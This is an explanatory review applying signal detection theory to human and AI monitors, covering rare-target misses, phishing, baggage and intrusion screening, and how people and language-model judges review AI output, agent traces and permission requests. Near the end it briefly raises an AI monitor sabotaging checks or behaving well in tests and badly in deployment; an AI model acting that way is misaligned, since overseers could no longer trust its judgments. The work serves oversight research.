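Rare threats make this worse, because false alarms then outnumber misses. In the example with 100 threats, the good monitor raises 1,980 false alarms and misses 20 threats. Reviewers will encounter far more false alarms than misses, although each miss may do much more harm.

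### Why do people miss rare targets?

Even without a monitor, people miss rare things more often than common ones, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which observers missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30 percent of targets that appeared in 1 percent of them.

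People miss more targets when targets are rare, and this seems to be mostly because they become less willing to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was about 1.8 standard deviations higher (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets, measured by d', differed by 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

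The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Results for d', which measures discrimination, also varied between studies, so rarity might affect discrimination in some tasks.

Requiring stronger evidence before reporting a rare target is right under the formula for beta* when misses and false alarms are equally serious, but not when a miss could let a weapon through.

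A higher c may also mean that people are giving up before they find the evidence, rather than weighing it more strictly. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that both the criterion and the time people took to declare an image empty changed with how common targets were, while d' did not. They proposed that people have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call an object a target and another for how long they search before stopping.

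Eye tracking supports the idea that people stop searching too early. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, most misses happen because people end the search without looking at the target. People also look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer, according to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

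But early stopping is probably only part of the explanation. Suppose someone finds 93 percent of targets and reports a target in 5 percent of empty images, which gives a d' of 3.1. If they gave up immediately on a quarter of the images, they would find 70 percent of targets and report one in about 4 percent of empty images. Their c would rise from about 0.1 to 0.6, as if they had become stricter, but their d' would fall to 2.3. For d' to stay at 3.1 while they found 70 percent of targets, they would have to report a target in only about 0.5 percent of empty images. Since d' doesn't consistently fall when targets are rare, the results suggest that people also demand more evidence, at least if the two bell curves have equal spread. Eye tracking supports this too, because people are more likely to dismiss a rare target than a common one even when they look at it.

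People may also miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10 or 50 percent of images. After a quarter of the images, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses.

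This result needs confirmation. Each person in the rare-target group gave only about 35 reports of what they were thinking after images that contained a target. People who sensed that they had been careless may also have been more willing to say that their minds had wandered. Finally, inattention should lower d', because an inattentive person takes in less evidence, but Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall.

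The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. Some misses are hasty key presses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers. An undo button would help with those misses, but not with targets the person never looked at.

Raising people's expectations of seeing a target can also reduce misses, while increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. It mixed in short bursts of images in which targets were common, and gave people feedback during those bursts. It also increased false alarms, as we would expect from a lower criterion.

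Feedback seems to influence whether people become more or less willing to report a rare target. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "no target" when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that an empty image was empty, which reinforces the expectation of finding nothing. Some experiments in which people classify single items without feedback have found the opposite, with people broadening the rare category to include more items. Security staff often don't learn whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate how reluctant they are to report a threat.

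Flags change the base rate too. At a base rate of 1 percent, a flag from the good monitor raises the chance of a threat to about 4 percent, and no flag lowers it to 0.25 percent. A reviewer who adapts to this may search flagged items more thoroughly and give up sooner on unflagged ones, which include all 20 threats the monitor missed. Wolfe feared a similar effect with scans that an AI rates as safe.

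### Phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful links. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, applied signal detection theory to phishing in two online experiments. They compared how people decide whether an email is phishing with how they decide what to do with it.

People performed differently in the two tasks, so their answers to "is this phishing?" may not predict what they will do with a suspicious message. Their decisions were affected by discrimination, the criterion, their confidence, and how serious they thought the consequences would be. Canfield and colleagues suggest giving people feedback on their ability and information about the consequences of phishing, perhaps starting with those who perform worst. Information about consequences doesn't help people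 identify which emails are fake, so it would most likely change the criterion.

That could still be worthwhile. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, analysed the costs and benefits of different measures and concluded that changing people's response bias brings a larger net benefit than improving their discrimination. If so, a general warning may be the right policy for phishing.

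When phishing is rare, a warning that only makes people more suspicious can lead them to reject many more genuine emails for each extra phishing email they catch. Suppose that 1 percent of emails are phishing and that a warning moves a reader with a d' of 1.5 from a criterion of +0.5 to zero. For every 1,000 emails, the reader catches about two more phishing emails and wrongly suspects about 120 more genuine ones, or nearly 70 for each extra catch. This may be worthwhile if the reader only spends a few seconds checking the sender's address, but not if the reader deletes invoices or sends the security team more reports than it can handle.

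Simulated phishing campaigns that count only how many employees click on fake phishing emails can't show whether employees also become more suspicious of genuine ones. To find out, an employer would also have to record how employees treat genuine emails that contain links, including how many they report or delete. The same applies to the warning banners that many organisations put on messages from outside. A banner that appears on every outside message works more like a general warning than a flag on the dangerous ones.

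Rarity makes phishing harder to catch as well. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied how common malicious emails were. According to Layman and Roden's summary, people became worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, and the effect appeared when only 1 percent were malicious. The summary doesn't give the rate of false alarms on genuine emails, so we can't tell from it whether people became worse at telling the two apart or only less willing to flag an email as malicious. Sawyer and Hancock also consider the possibility that attackers could deliberately create these conditions to exploit the human reviewer instead of the software.

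### Baggage screening

Airport screeners look for rare targets in cluttered images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites research in which baggage screeners missed as many as 95 percent of targets. A miss rate alone doesn't show whether the screeners couldn't recognise the threats, stopped searching too early or were too reluctant to open bags.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an analysis of a large dataset from a mobile game in which players searched simulated baggage for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, and players found them in only 27 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Here too, without false alarms for each type of item, we can't say how much of the gap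 comes from players' ability to tell threats from harmless items. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

The best test of alerts in this setting is *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without a text verdict from an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about what they were looking for, and how common knives were.

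In all three, performance with the aid was closest to the coin-flip strategy from the dot experiments, in which people who disagree with the aid follow it half the time. For someone with a d' of 2, that strategy would raise d' by only about a third as much as the best use of the aid's verdicts. An aid this accurate can improve discrimination, but people miss most of the possible gain. Neither the timing of the verdict nor the frequency of knives made much difference to this, so better timing alone is unlikely to fix it.

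### Intrusion alarms

Security analysts who review intrusion alarms rarely look at network events that the system didn't flag. Their work therefore tests how well they can tell the few true alarms from the many false ones.

Layman and Roden tested how the share of false alarms affects people's ability to catch threats. Their 52 participants, recruited mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, played junior analysts. Each alarm concerned an employee's account that had been accessed from two distant cities within a short time. Participants saw details such as the number of failed logins and the chance that the employee was using a service that disguises their location. They could consult a guide before deciding whether to pass the alarm to a senior analyst.

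Everyone judged 50 alarms. For one group, 25 of these were real, and for the other only seven were. Nobody told participants how reliable the system was or whether their answers were right. The false-alarm rate, d' and c below follow approximately from the group averages:

| | Half of the alarms false | 86 percent of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 28% | 23% |
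| d' | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| c | −0.09 | +0.12 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 76% |
| Passed-on alarms that were real (average) | 80% | 42% |
| Time for all the alarms | 14 minutes | 19 minutes |

The two groups' hit rates did not differ significantly. A much smaller share of the alarms the second group passed on were real, and Layman and Roden conclude that reducing false alarms to 50 percent would greatly improve analysts' accuracy. But the difference in base rates alone can explain the smaller share. If the first group had judged the second group's alarms with the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 31 percent of the alarms they passed on would have been real.

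The two groups were about equally good at telling real alarms from false ones. The group for whom real alarms were rare was slightly less willing to call an alarm real, as in the low-prevalence effect. Both differences are too small to mean much, because with only seven real alarms, missing one more lowers a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. The experiment also can't show whether having an intrusion detection system helps people find attacks, because everyone judged only alarms.

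The effect on time is clearer. People took about 21 seconds per alarm when most were false and about 16 seconds when half were. This doesn't prove that people became more careful, because false alarms may take longer to judge. Even at these speeds, reviewing the good monitor's 2,060 flags would take about 12 hours, compared with about an hour for the much better monitor's 179. Real investigations can take far longer, and even an analyst who judges flags well will leave some unread if they run out of time.

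Security analysts distinguish false alarms, where nothing relevant happened, from benign triggers, where the system correctly detected something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an outdated program that an old machine still needs. A study that counts benign triggers as false alarms will make the monitor look worse at detection than it is. Analysts are right to dismiss both, but reducing benign triggers requires changing the alarm rules rather than building a better detector.

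In another experiment that Layman and Roden describe, Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52 percent were real and another on alarms of which only 12 percent were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32 percent were real. The group that had seen more real attacks in training caught a larger share of the attacks and mistook a smaller share of the harmless events for attacks, so it must have become better at telling the two apart. Training people on a realistic mix of alarms may therefore be a mistake, because it gives them so few attacks to learn from.

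In the other experiment, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that general security expertise helped people detect attacks, but that knowing the particular network affected their accuracy more. An alarm that also shows what normal activity looks like on that network could give analysts, including new ones, some of this knowledge.

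## Do flags, critiques and confidence marks help people who review AI output?

An AI system's essay, program or series of actions can go wrong at any point and in many ways, whereas a bag either contains a knife or doesn't. People who check AI work may get disclaimers, certainty scores, critiques or summaries of what the AI did. Researchers have tested all of these, but many of their experiments count only the mistakes people catch.

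### How well do people do without alerts?

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how experts judged the scores an AI system gave to teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points off on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were planted.

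The experts disagreed with the AI in 44 percent of cases where its score was a planted error and in 10 percent where it was about right. These rates give a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about +0.7, and the positive c means the experts needed fairly strong evidence before disputing a score. With the same d' and a neutral criterion, they would have caught 71 percent of the errors and wrongly disputed 29 percent of the sound scores. A general warning could therefore lead them to catch many more errors without making them better at telling wrong scores from sound ones.

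After seeing a planted error, the experts changed their own score 21 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent after a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already scored each video themselves, and an expert whose score is sensible should keep it when the AI is wrong. Only 17 percent of the changes they made after planted errors moved away from the correct score and towards the AI's wrong one.

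Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, on face recognition, in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. They recruited 814 volunteers and analysed the answers of 801. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial algorithm would have matched at some security setting, and three showed the same person. The volunteers never saw the algorithm's decision, so the results measure how well they could tell on their own whether two photographs showed the same person.

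If we count rejecting a false match as a hit, the results for the three levels of security are:

| Security level at which the algorithm made the error | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 91% | 33% | 1.81 | −0.46 |
| Medium | 90% | 33% | 1.70 | −0.41 |
| Higher | 79% | 33% | 1.24 | −0.18 |

An algorithm with a stricter setting makes fewer false matches, but the ones that remain are harder for people to spot. Edakoth and colleagues also interpret the change in c as a change in how people judged the pairs. That seems unlikely, because the pairs came in random order and nobody knew which level a pair belonged to. A simpler explanation is that the harder pairs gave weaker evidence of a mismatch, which moves the midpoint between the two bell curves. Because c is measured from that midpoint, it changes even if people keep the same cutoff.

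Untrained people caught about 80 percent of the hardest false matches but also rejected a third of the genuine ones. If one match in 1,000 were false, reviewers with these rates would reject about 330 genuine matches for every false one they saw. The test may overstate how often people reject genuine matches, since three quarters of its pairs showed different people.

People also found some algorithms' errors easier to spot than others'. The four algorithms were about equally accurate, but at the higher security level people's d' ranged from 1.06 for one algorithm's errors to 1.44 for another's. An organisation that relies on human review may do better with a slightly less accurate AI if its mistakes are easier for people to spot.

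### Do warnings about AI mistakes help?

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested such a warning on 419 people, who rated the accuracy of a language model's answers to questions. Some answers were genuine, while others contained small or large hallucinations (false statements the model made up). The warning lowered ratings of the false answers but had no significant effect on ratings of the genuine ones.

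This is more encouraging than the experiment in which a general warning lowered belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. People may have read the answers more carefully after the warning, but greater suspicion could also produce this pattern. For example, a reader with a d' of 1.5 might lower the criterion for rejecting an answer from a demanding +1 to +0.5. The reader would then reject 20 more of every 100 false answers, but only about seven more of every 100 genuine ones. An experiment could easily detect the larger change and miss the smaller one. The study's main results don't include d', so either explanation is possible.

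*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) used signal detection theory and found no benefit from telling people to be sceptical. In four experiments, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated pictures, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice began at about 90 percent, fell to 45 percent, and then recovered. Before the session with advice, half the people received neutral instructions and half were told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

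| Change in d' compared with working alone | Neutral instructions | Told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Images where the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Images where the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

People instructed to be cautious gained slightly less from right advice and perhaps lost slightly less from wrong advice, though only the first difference was statistically clear. We would expect this pattern if the instruction made people a little less willing to follow any advice but didn't help them see which advice was wrong. Because about 80 percent of the advice was right, even a small general loss of trust did more harm than good.

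The two sets of instructions differed only modestly, because the neutral group also learned that the AI could make errors. The warning also appeared only once, before the task. The paper cites an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance, so timing may matter. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) compared timing more directly in two online experiments where people checked information that an AI had extracted from documents. One experiment varied what people learned before the task, and the other varied what they saw during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors, so information given in advance can make a difference, at least in some tasks.

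### Do marks and certainty scores help?

In an earlier experiment, *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, the same group (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of giving people information during the task. They asked 187 people, mostly students, to imagine that they worked in a personnel department and to find the mistakes an AI had made when copying details such as addresses and degrees from five CVs into a form. Some participants also saw coloured lines linking each detail to its place in the CV, and a score showing how certain the AI was about it.

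These aids raised the share of mistakes that people found from 88 to 93 percent. The links could improve reviewers' own ability to tell mistakes from correct details (d'), because reviewers don't have to search the CV for the source of each detail. However, Braun and colleagues defined performance as the share of mistakes found and did not report how often people rejected correct details. If people wrongly rejected 5 percent of correct details both with and without the aids, d' rose by about 0.3, but if the aids raised that rate from 5 to 9 percent, d' did not change.

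The certainty scores were also unrealistically good. The AI showed low certainty whenever it was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who rejected every uncertain detail would have made no errors of either kind. A real system sometimes gives high certainty scores to wrong answers, and the experiment can't show how people would respond to those. In mammography, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

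People found a smaller share of the AI's mistakes when it made fewer of them. They caught 94 percent when 40 percent of the details were wrong, but 88 percent when 10 percent were. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in baggage screening, where screeners miss more of the targets when targets are rare. Showing the details in small batches had no clear effect overall, but when only 10 percent were wrong, it raised the share of mistakes found from 84 to 91 percent. Batches may therefore help mainly when mistakes are scarce and easy to overlook in a long list.

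### Do critiques find real flaws or invent them?

A critique gives the reviewer a specific objection to check. In an early experiment, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of texts. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who saw these critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people without help.

That is a large gain, but it counts only the real flaws people found. To rule out that reviewers just became more suspicious, researchers need to know how often reviewers accepted mistaken criticisms, preferably including criticisms of sound summaries.

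In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of computer code, caught more bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, which suggests that they filtered out some of its false alarms. However, the main tests used code with known bugs, so they don't measure how often a reviewer using CriticGPT would reject a program that worked.

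A critique can reveal a flaw that people would otherwise miss. One video in the EduPanel study put DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one admitted not knowing enough biology to judge it. The AI identified the mistake and gave the correct timing, which the experts could look up. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 cases in which the AI seemed to identify something that the experts as a group had missed.

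The experts' scores also became more accurate after they saw the AI's comments. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the five-point scale, excluding scores the researchers had altered. But nobody rescored the videos without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same video twice. The AI's comments also influenced the researcher who decided which scores were correct. When the correct scores were based only on the experts' original scores, the improvement was smaller, between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

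Advice about what to check may be less useful than it sounds. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to judge an AI's answers to 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI, an early version of GPT-4, was right 75 percent of the time. For each question, the freelancers saw the AI's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also saw the same AI's suggestions for what to look up to verify its answer.

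People with the suggestions chose the right answer 73 percent of the time, and people without them 74 percent. Neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. Specialists thought that at least one suggestion for each wrong answer could help a non-expert find the mistake. But often fewer than half of the six suggestions were useful, and the rest could waste research time.

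Looking up information also made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Any alert that prompts a longer look could have the same effect, because reviewers who start with the AI's conclusion and look for information about it may find more reasons to believe it.

A correct rejection doesn't prove that a critique worked. A reviewer might reject a flawed solution because of a supposed mistake in step two when the real mistake is in step five. That would count as a hit, but the reviewer might just as easily have rejected a sound solution for the same reason. *FindTheFlaws* contains long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Experts have confirmed some as correct and marked the errors in others, so researchers can use the collection to measure false alarms and to check whether a reviewer found the actual flaw.

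### Should reviewers see the AI's verdict?

An assistant that checks facts can show reviewers the evidence it found, its verdict, or both. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compared these options for people checking factual claims in AI output. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

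This supports the hint from Benk and Miller's word-theme experiment, in which people who explored evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift in criterion. Reviewers who see only evidence must reach their own conclusion, so a mistaken verdict can't sway them.

Hiding a good verdict, though, deprives the reviewer of useful information. In the earlier worked example, the best use of a monitor's flags raised team d' from 1.5 to 2.06. To be equally useful, evidence alone would have to raise the reviewer's own d' by as much. That is more likely when the evidence is easy to understand, such as a search result that plainly contradicts a date. A specialist's report that the reviewer can't follow may add little without its conclusion.

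### Do arguments for both sides help?

Another way to keep people from simply accepting an AI's answer is to show them the best case for each alternative. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 192 people. Each person answered four two-choice questions. For each question, they guessed first, discussed it with an early ChatGPT model, and then gave a final answer. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

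Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments helped people reach the right answer when the model's answer was wrong, with no corresponding loss when it was right. The second finding is crucial because the first alone could mean either that people became better at recognising the model's mistakes or that they simply trusted it less.

The published figures allow a rough signal detection analysis of both groups together. The model was wrong on 192 questions, and people still answered 72 of them (38 percent) correctly. Overall accuracy was 71 percent, so they must have been right on about 82 percent of the 576 questions the model got right. If rejecting a wrong answer is a hit, the hit rate is 38 percent and the false-alarm rate is about 18 percent. That gives a d' of about 0.6 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones and usually accepted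 both.

Even this d' somewhat overstates how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one earlier. In 40 others, people caught the model in contradictions, pieced together the answer from different replies, or did both. The remaining cases included mistaken entries and lucky guesses.

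Overall accuracy helps show whether the arguments improved people's judgment or only made them more suspicious. At a d' of 0.6, with three quarters of the model's answers correct, becoming more suspicious (lowering the criterion) makes people less accurate. A shift from +0.8 to +0.4, for example, would cut accuracy from about 72 to 68 percent. Yet people who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the others. If that difference is real, the arguments must have improved discrimination. But it was not statistically significant, and the finding about wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so the evidence for better judgment is promising but inconclusive.

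People who read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer, and the experiment found no significant evidence that this depended on whether the answer was right. Their probability estimates were less accurate as a result. Confidently following a model that is right three quarters of the time will usually make a person's estimate more accurate, whereas someone who has read a good case for both sides may choose correctly but feel unsure.

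Neither group beat the model's 75 percent accuracy, which a person could match by copying every answer and catching none of the mistakes. If missing an AI's mistake is much worse than rejecting a correct answer, people who catch 38 percent of the mistakes may be more useful than people who always agree, even if they are slightly less accurate overall.

Arguments on both sides may affect machine judges differently from human ones. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which weaker language models judged the answers of stronger ones. Seeing the opposing argument helped the judges when the stronger model was wrong but hurt them when it was right. We would expect this pattern if the judges had become more suspicious.

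Results were more encouraging in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), where people who discussed difficult questions with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and followed the AI when they didn't. That is a sensible way to combine independent knowledge, and it helps the team tell right answers from wrong ones, but it isn't evidence that people can detect flaws in an AI's reasoning on subjects they know nothing about.

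### Can people follow what an agent did?

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms and running code. They usually leave a trace, a record of their actions and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, with 12 people each, on how people use traces to check the work of an agent that operates a web browser.

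In the opening study, people used the agent's standard interface and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 finished attempts ended with a wrong answer. People missed small errors that changed the result, and they complained that the traces were long and repetitive.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays. People found the most errors with the one that focused on the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A summary of the process seems to encourage this mistake, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page.

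For the last study, the team built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement in accuracy.

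The time saved lets reviewers check more tasks. But when people using the new interface missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the old one. That could be dangerous if an organisation sends answers accepted with low confidence to a colleague for a second check, because fewer of the missed errors could reach the colleague.

Some agents also ask for permission before they do something that can't be undone, such as making a payment. A company can easily count how often users approve these requests, and a very high approval rate may look like proof that people have stopped paying attention. But the rate alone can't show that. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of which the user should refuse. These three users all approve about 95 percent:

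| User | Bad requests refused (out of 50) | Good requests refused (out of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every bad request | 50 | 0 |
| Has a d' of 2 and a c of +0.95 | 26 | 24 |
| Refuses 5 percent at random | 2 or 3 | about 47 |

A change in the approval rate is just as ambiguous. The rate may rise because users have become careless, because they have learned which requests are safe, or because the agent now makes fewer bad ones. To tell which, the company has to know which requests were bad. It could add test requests that users ought to refuse but that do no harm if approved, then compare how often users refuse those with how often they refuse ordinary, acceptable ones. A test of warnings beside risky requests needs the same two refusal rates.

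### What happens when the reviewer is another AI?

Companies increasingly use language models to review the work of other models. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, all five reviewers were language models, and no people took part. These are the combined results for all five:

| What the reviewers saw about the earlier checking | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
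| Nothing | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| A short summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| A detailed account | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| A detailed account with an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A detailed account of the checking made reviewers more suspicious here, although many people worry that a polished explanation will make them gullible. The d' values are imprecise because reviewers missed almost no errors, so the values depend heavily on the correction for perfect scores. But false alarms clearly increased, while the share of flawed recommendations that reviewers missed fell only from 1.4 percent without an account of the checking to zero with a detailed one. If half of the recommendations are flawed, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed flaw does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

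A much simpler change, adding restaurant names, did improve discrimination. In the results above, the reviewers saw customer reviews without the restaurants' names. When the researchers added them, false alarms fell sharply, while the models still caught nearly all the errors. In the most suspicious model, the false alarm rate with the longest account of checking fell from 96 to 65 percent. In about 60 percent of the earlier false alarms, the reviewer had complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and this complaint disappeared.

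Even with the names added, three of the models still rejected more good recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. They often treated a requirement as violated because no review explicitly confirmed that the restaurant met it.

Having a person check a model's less confident rejections would not have caught the most suspicious model's false alarms. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another model, Gemma, gave more useful confidence scores, which were about 16 points lower when it wrongly rejected something. Before using an AI reviewer's confidence to decide what people should check, an organisation should test the reviewer on work known to be sound.

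## What does this mean for overseeing AI systems more capable than their reviewers?

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tried it on a small scale. They gave university graduates the last two and hardest multiple-choice questions from Chinese high school mathematics exams. People working alone got 44 percent right, while the larger of two AI models got 63 percent. After reading two of that model's solutions, people got 69 percent right. Adding the model's critiques of its solutions raised this to 70 percent, but adding critiques of the critiques lowered it to 66 percent.

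People with this help did slightly better than the AI, although they couldn't have answered most of the questions themselves. The percentages are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so their seven-point lead would be only four or five questions and could be due to chance. Their success also depended heavily on the AI, since they reached only 53 to 56 percent with the smaller model, which got 46 percent right.

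### How much can a weak reviewer add?

Most of the earlier examples used a reviewer with a d' of 1.5, only slightly worse than the good monitor's 1.68. As AI work becomes harder to check, the reviewer's own discrimination falls. If the reviewer and the monitor make independent errors, the Pythagorean formula gives the most they can achieve together:

| Reviewer's own d' | Best combined d' | Combined d' if both get equal weight |
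|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.96 | 1.90 |
| 0.6 | 1.78 | 1.61 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.40 |

If the reviewer's d' is 0.3 and half the outputs are flawed, combining the reviewer's judgment with the monitor's in the best possible way would improve on the monitor's accuracy of about 80 percent by less than half a percentage point. Giving the two judgments equal weight would lower accuracy to 76 percent. With this monitor, equal weighting lowers accuracy whenever the reviewer's d' is below about 0.7.

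If the monitor gives only yes-or-no flags, the best criteria for this reviewer are −4.6 for flagged outputs and +4.6 for the rest, which in practice means following the monitor every time. A reviewer who always agrees with the monitor may therefore be doing the best they can, but their approval adds no protection.

An average d' can hide outputs on which people still do better than the AI. In the fact-checking experiments that compared evidence with verdicts (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*), people and an AI judged 1,918 sentences. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual people 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3 percent.

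Jain and colleagues also give reasons to keep people involved that don't depend on average accuracy. An AI monitor might learn to sabotage the checking, and people have to decide what they want from an AI in new situations. If a monitor might behave well in tests and badly in use, reviewers can't safely use its measured d' to decide how much weight to give its judgments.

### What if the monitor makes the same mistakes?

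If the errors of the reviewer and the monitor instead have a correlation of ρ, both among flawed outputs and among sound ones, the highest combined d' is

√[(d'1² + d'2² − 2ρ × d'1 × d'2)/(1 − ρ²)]

This is the two-person case of a team formula in Sorkin (2002), *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*. For a reviewer with a d' of 1.5 and the good monitor, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the ceiling from about 2.25 to 1.85. A correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 1.70, barely better than the monitor alone.

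The weaker judge adds nothing when the correlation between the two judges' errors equals the weaker d' divided by the stronger one. (*A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion* gives an equivalent condition for combining two cues to how heavy an object is.) That correlation is about 0.89 for the reviewer with a d' of 1.5 but only 0.18 for one with a d' of 0.3, so even a slight tendency to make the same mistakes as the monitor can cancel what a weak reviewer adds.

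Organisations often use one AI to check another, so the correlation between AI models matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judging the same claims. If p1 and p2 are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their yes-or-no errors, the share that both accept is

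p1 × p2 + r × √[p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)]

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one of the paper's analyses, this would rise to 9.8 percent. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families, it would be 8.2 percent. Lowering each model's error rate to 15 percent would help more than using different families, since two models from the same family would then both accept 6.8 percent of false claims.

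The measured benefit of mixing families was even less reliable. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With one kind of probe, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With the other kind, theшares were 8.4 percent and 8.9 percent. So a monitor from a different company isn't necessarily much safer, and its accuracy may matter more than who made it.

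(These correlations are between yes-or-no errors, which makes them look smaller than correlations in the underlying evidence. If two models each accept a fifth of false claims, an error correlation of 0.28 corresponds to nearly 0.5 in the evidence, about the same as in the worked example.)

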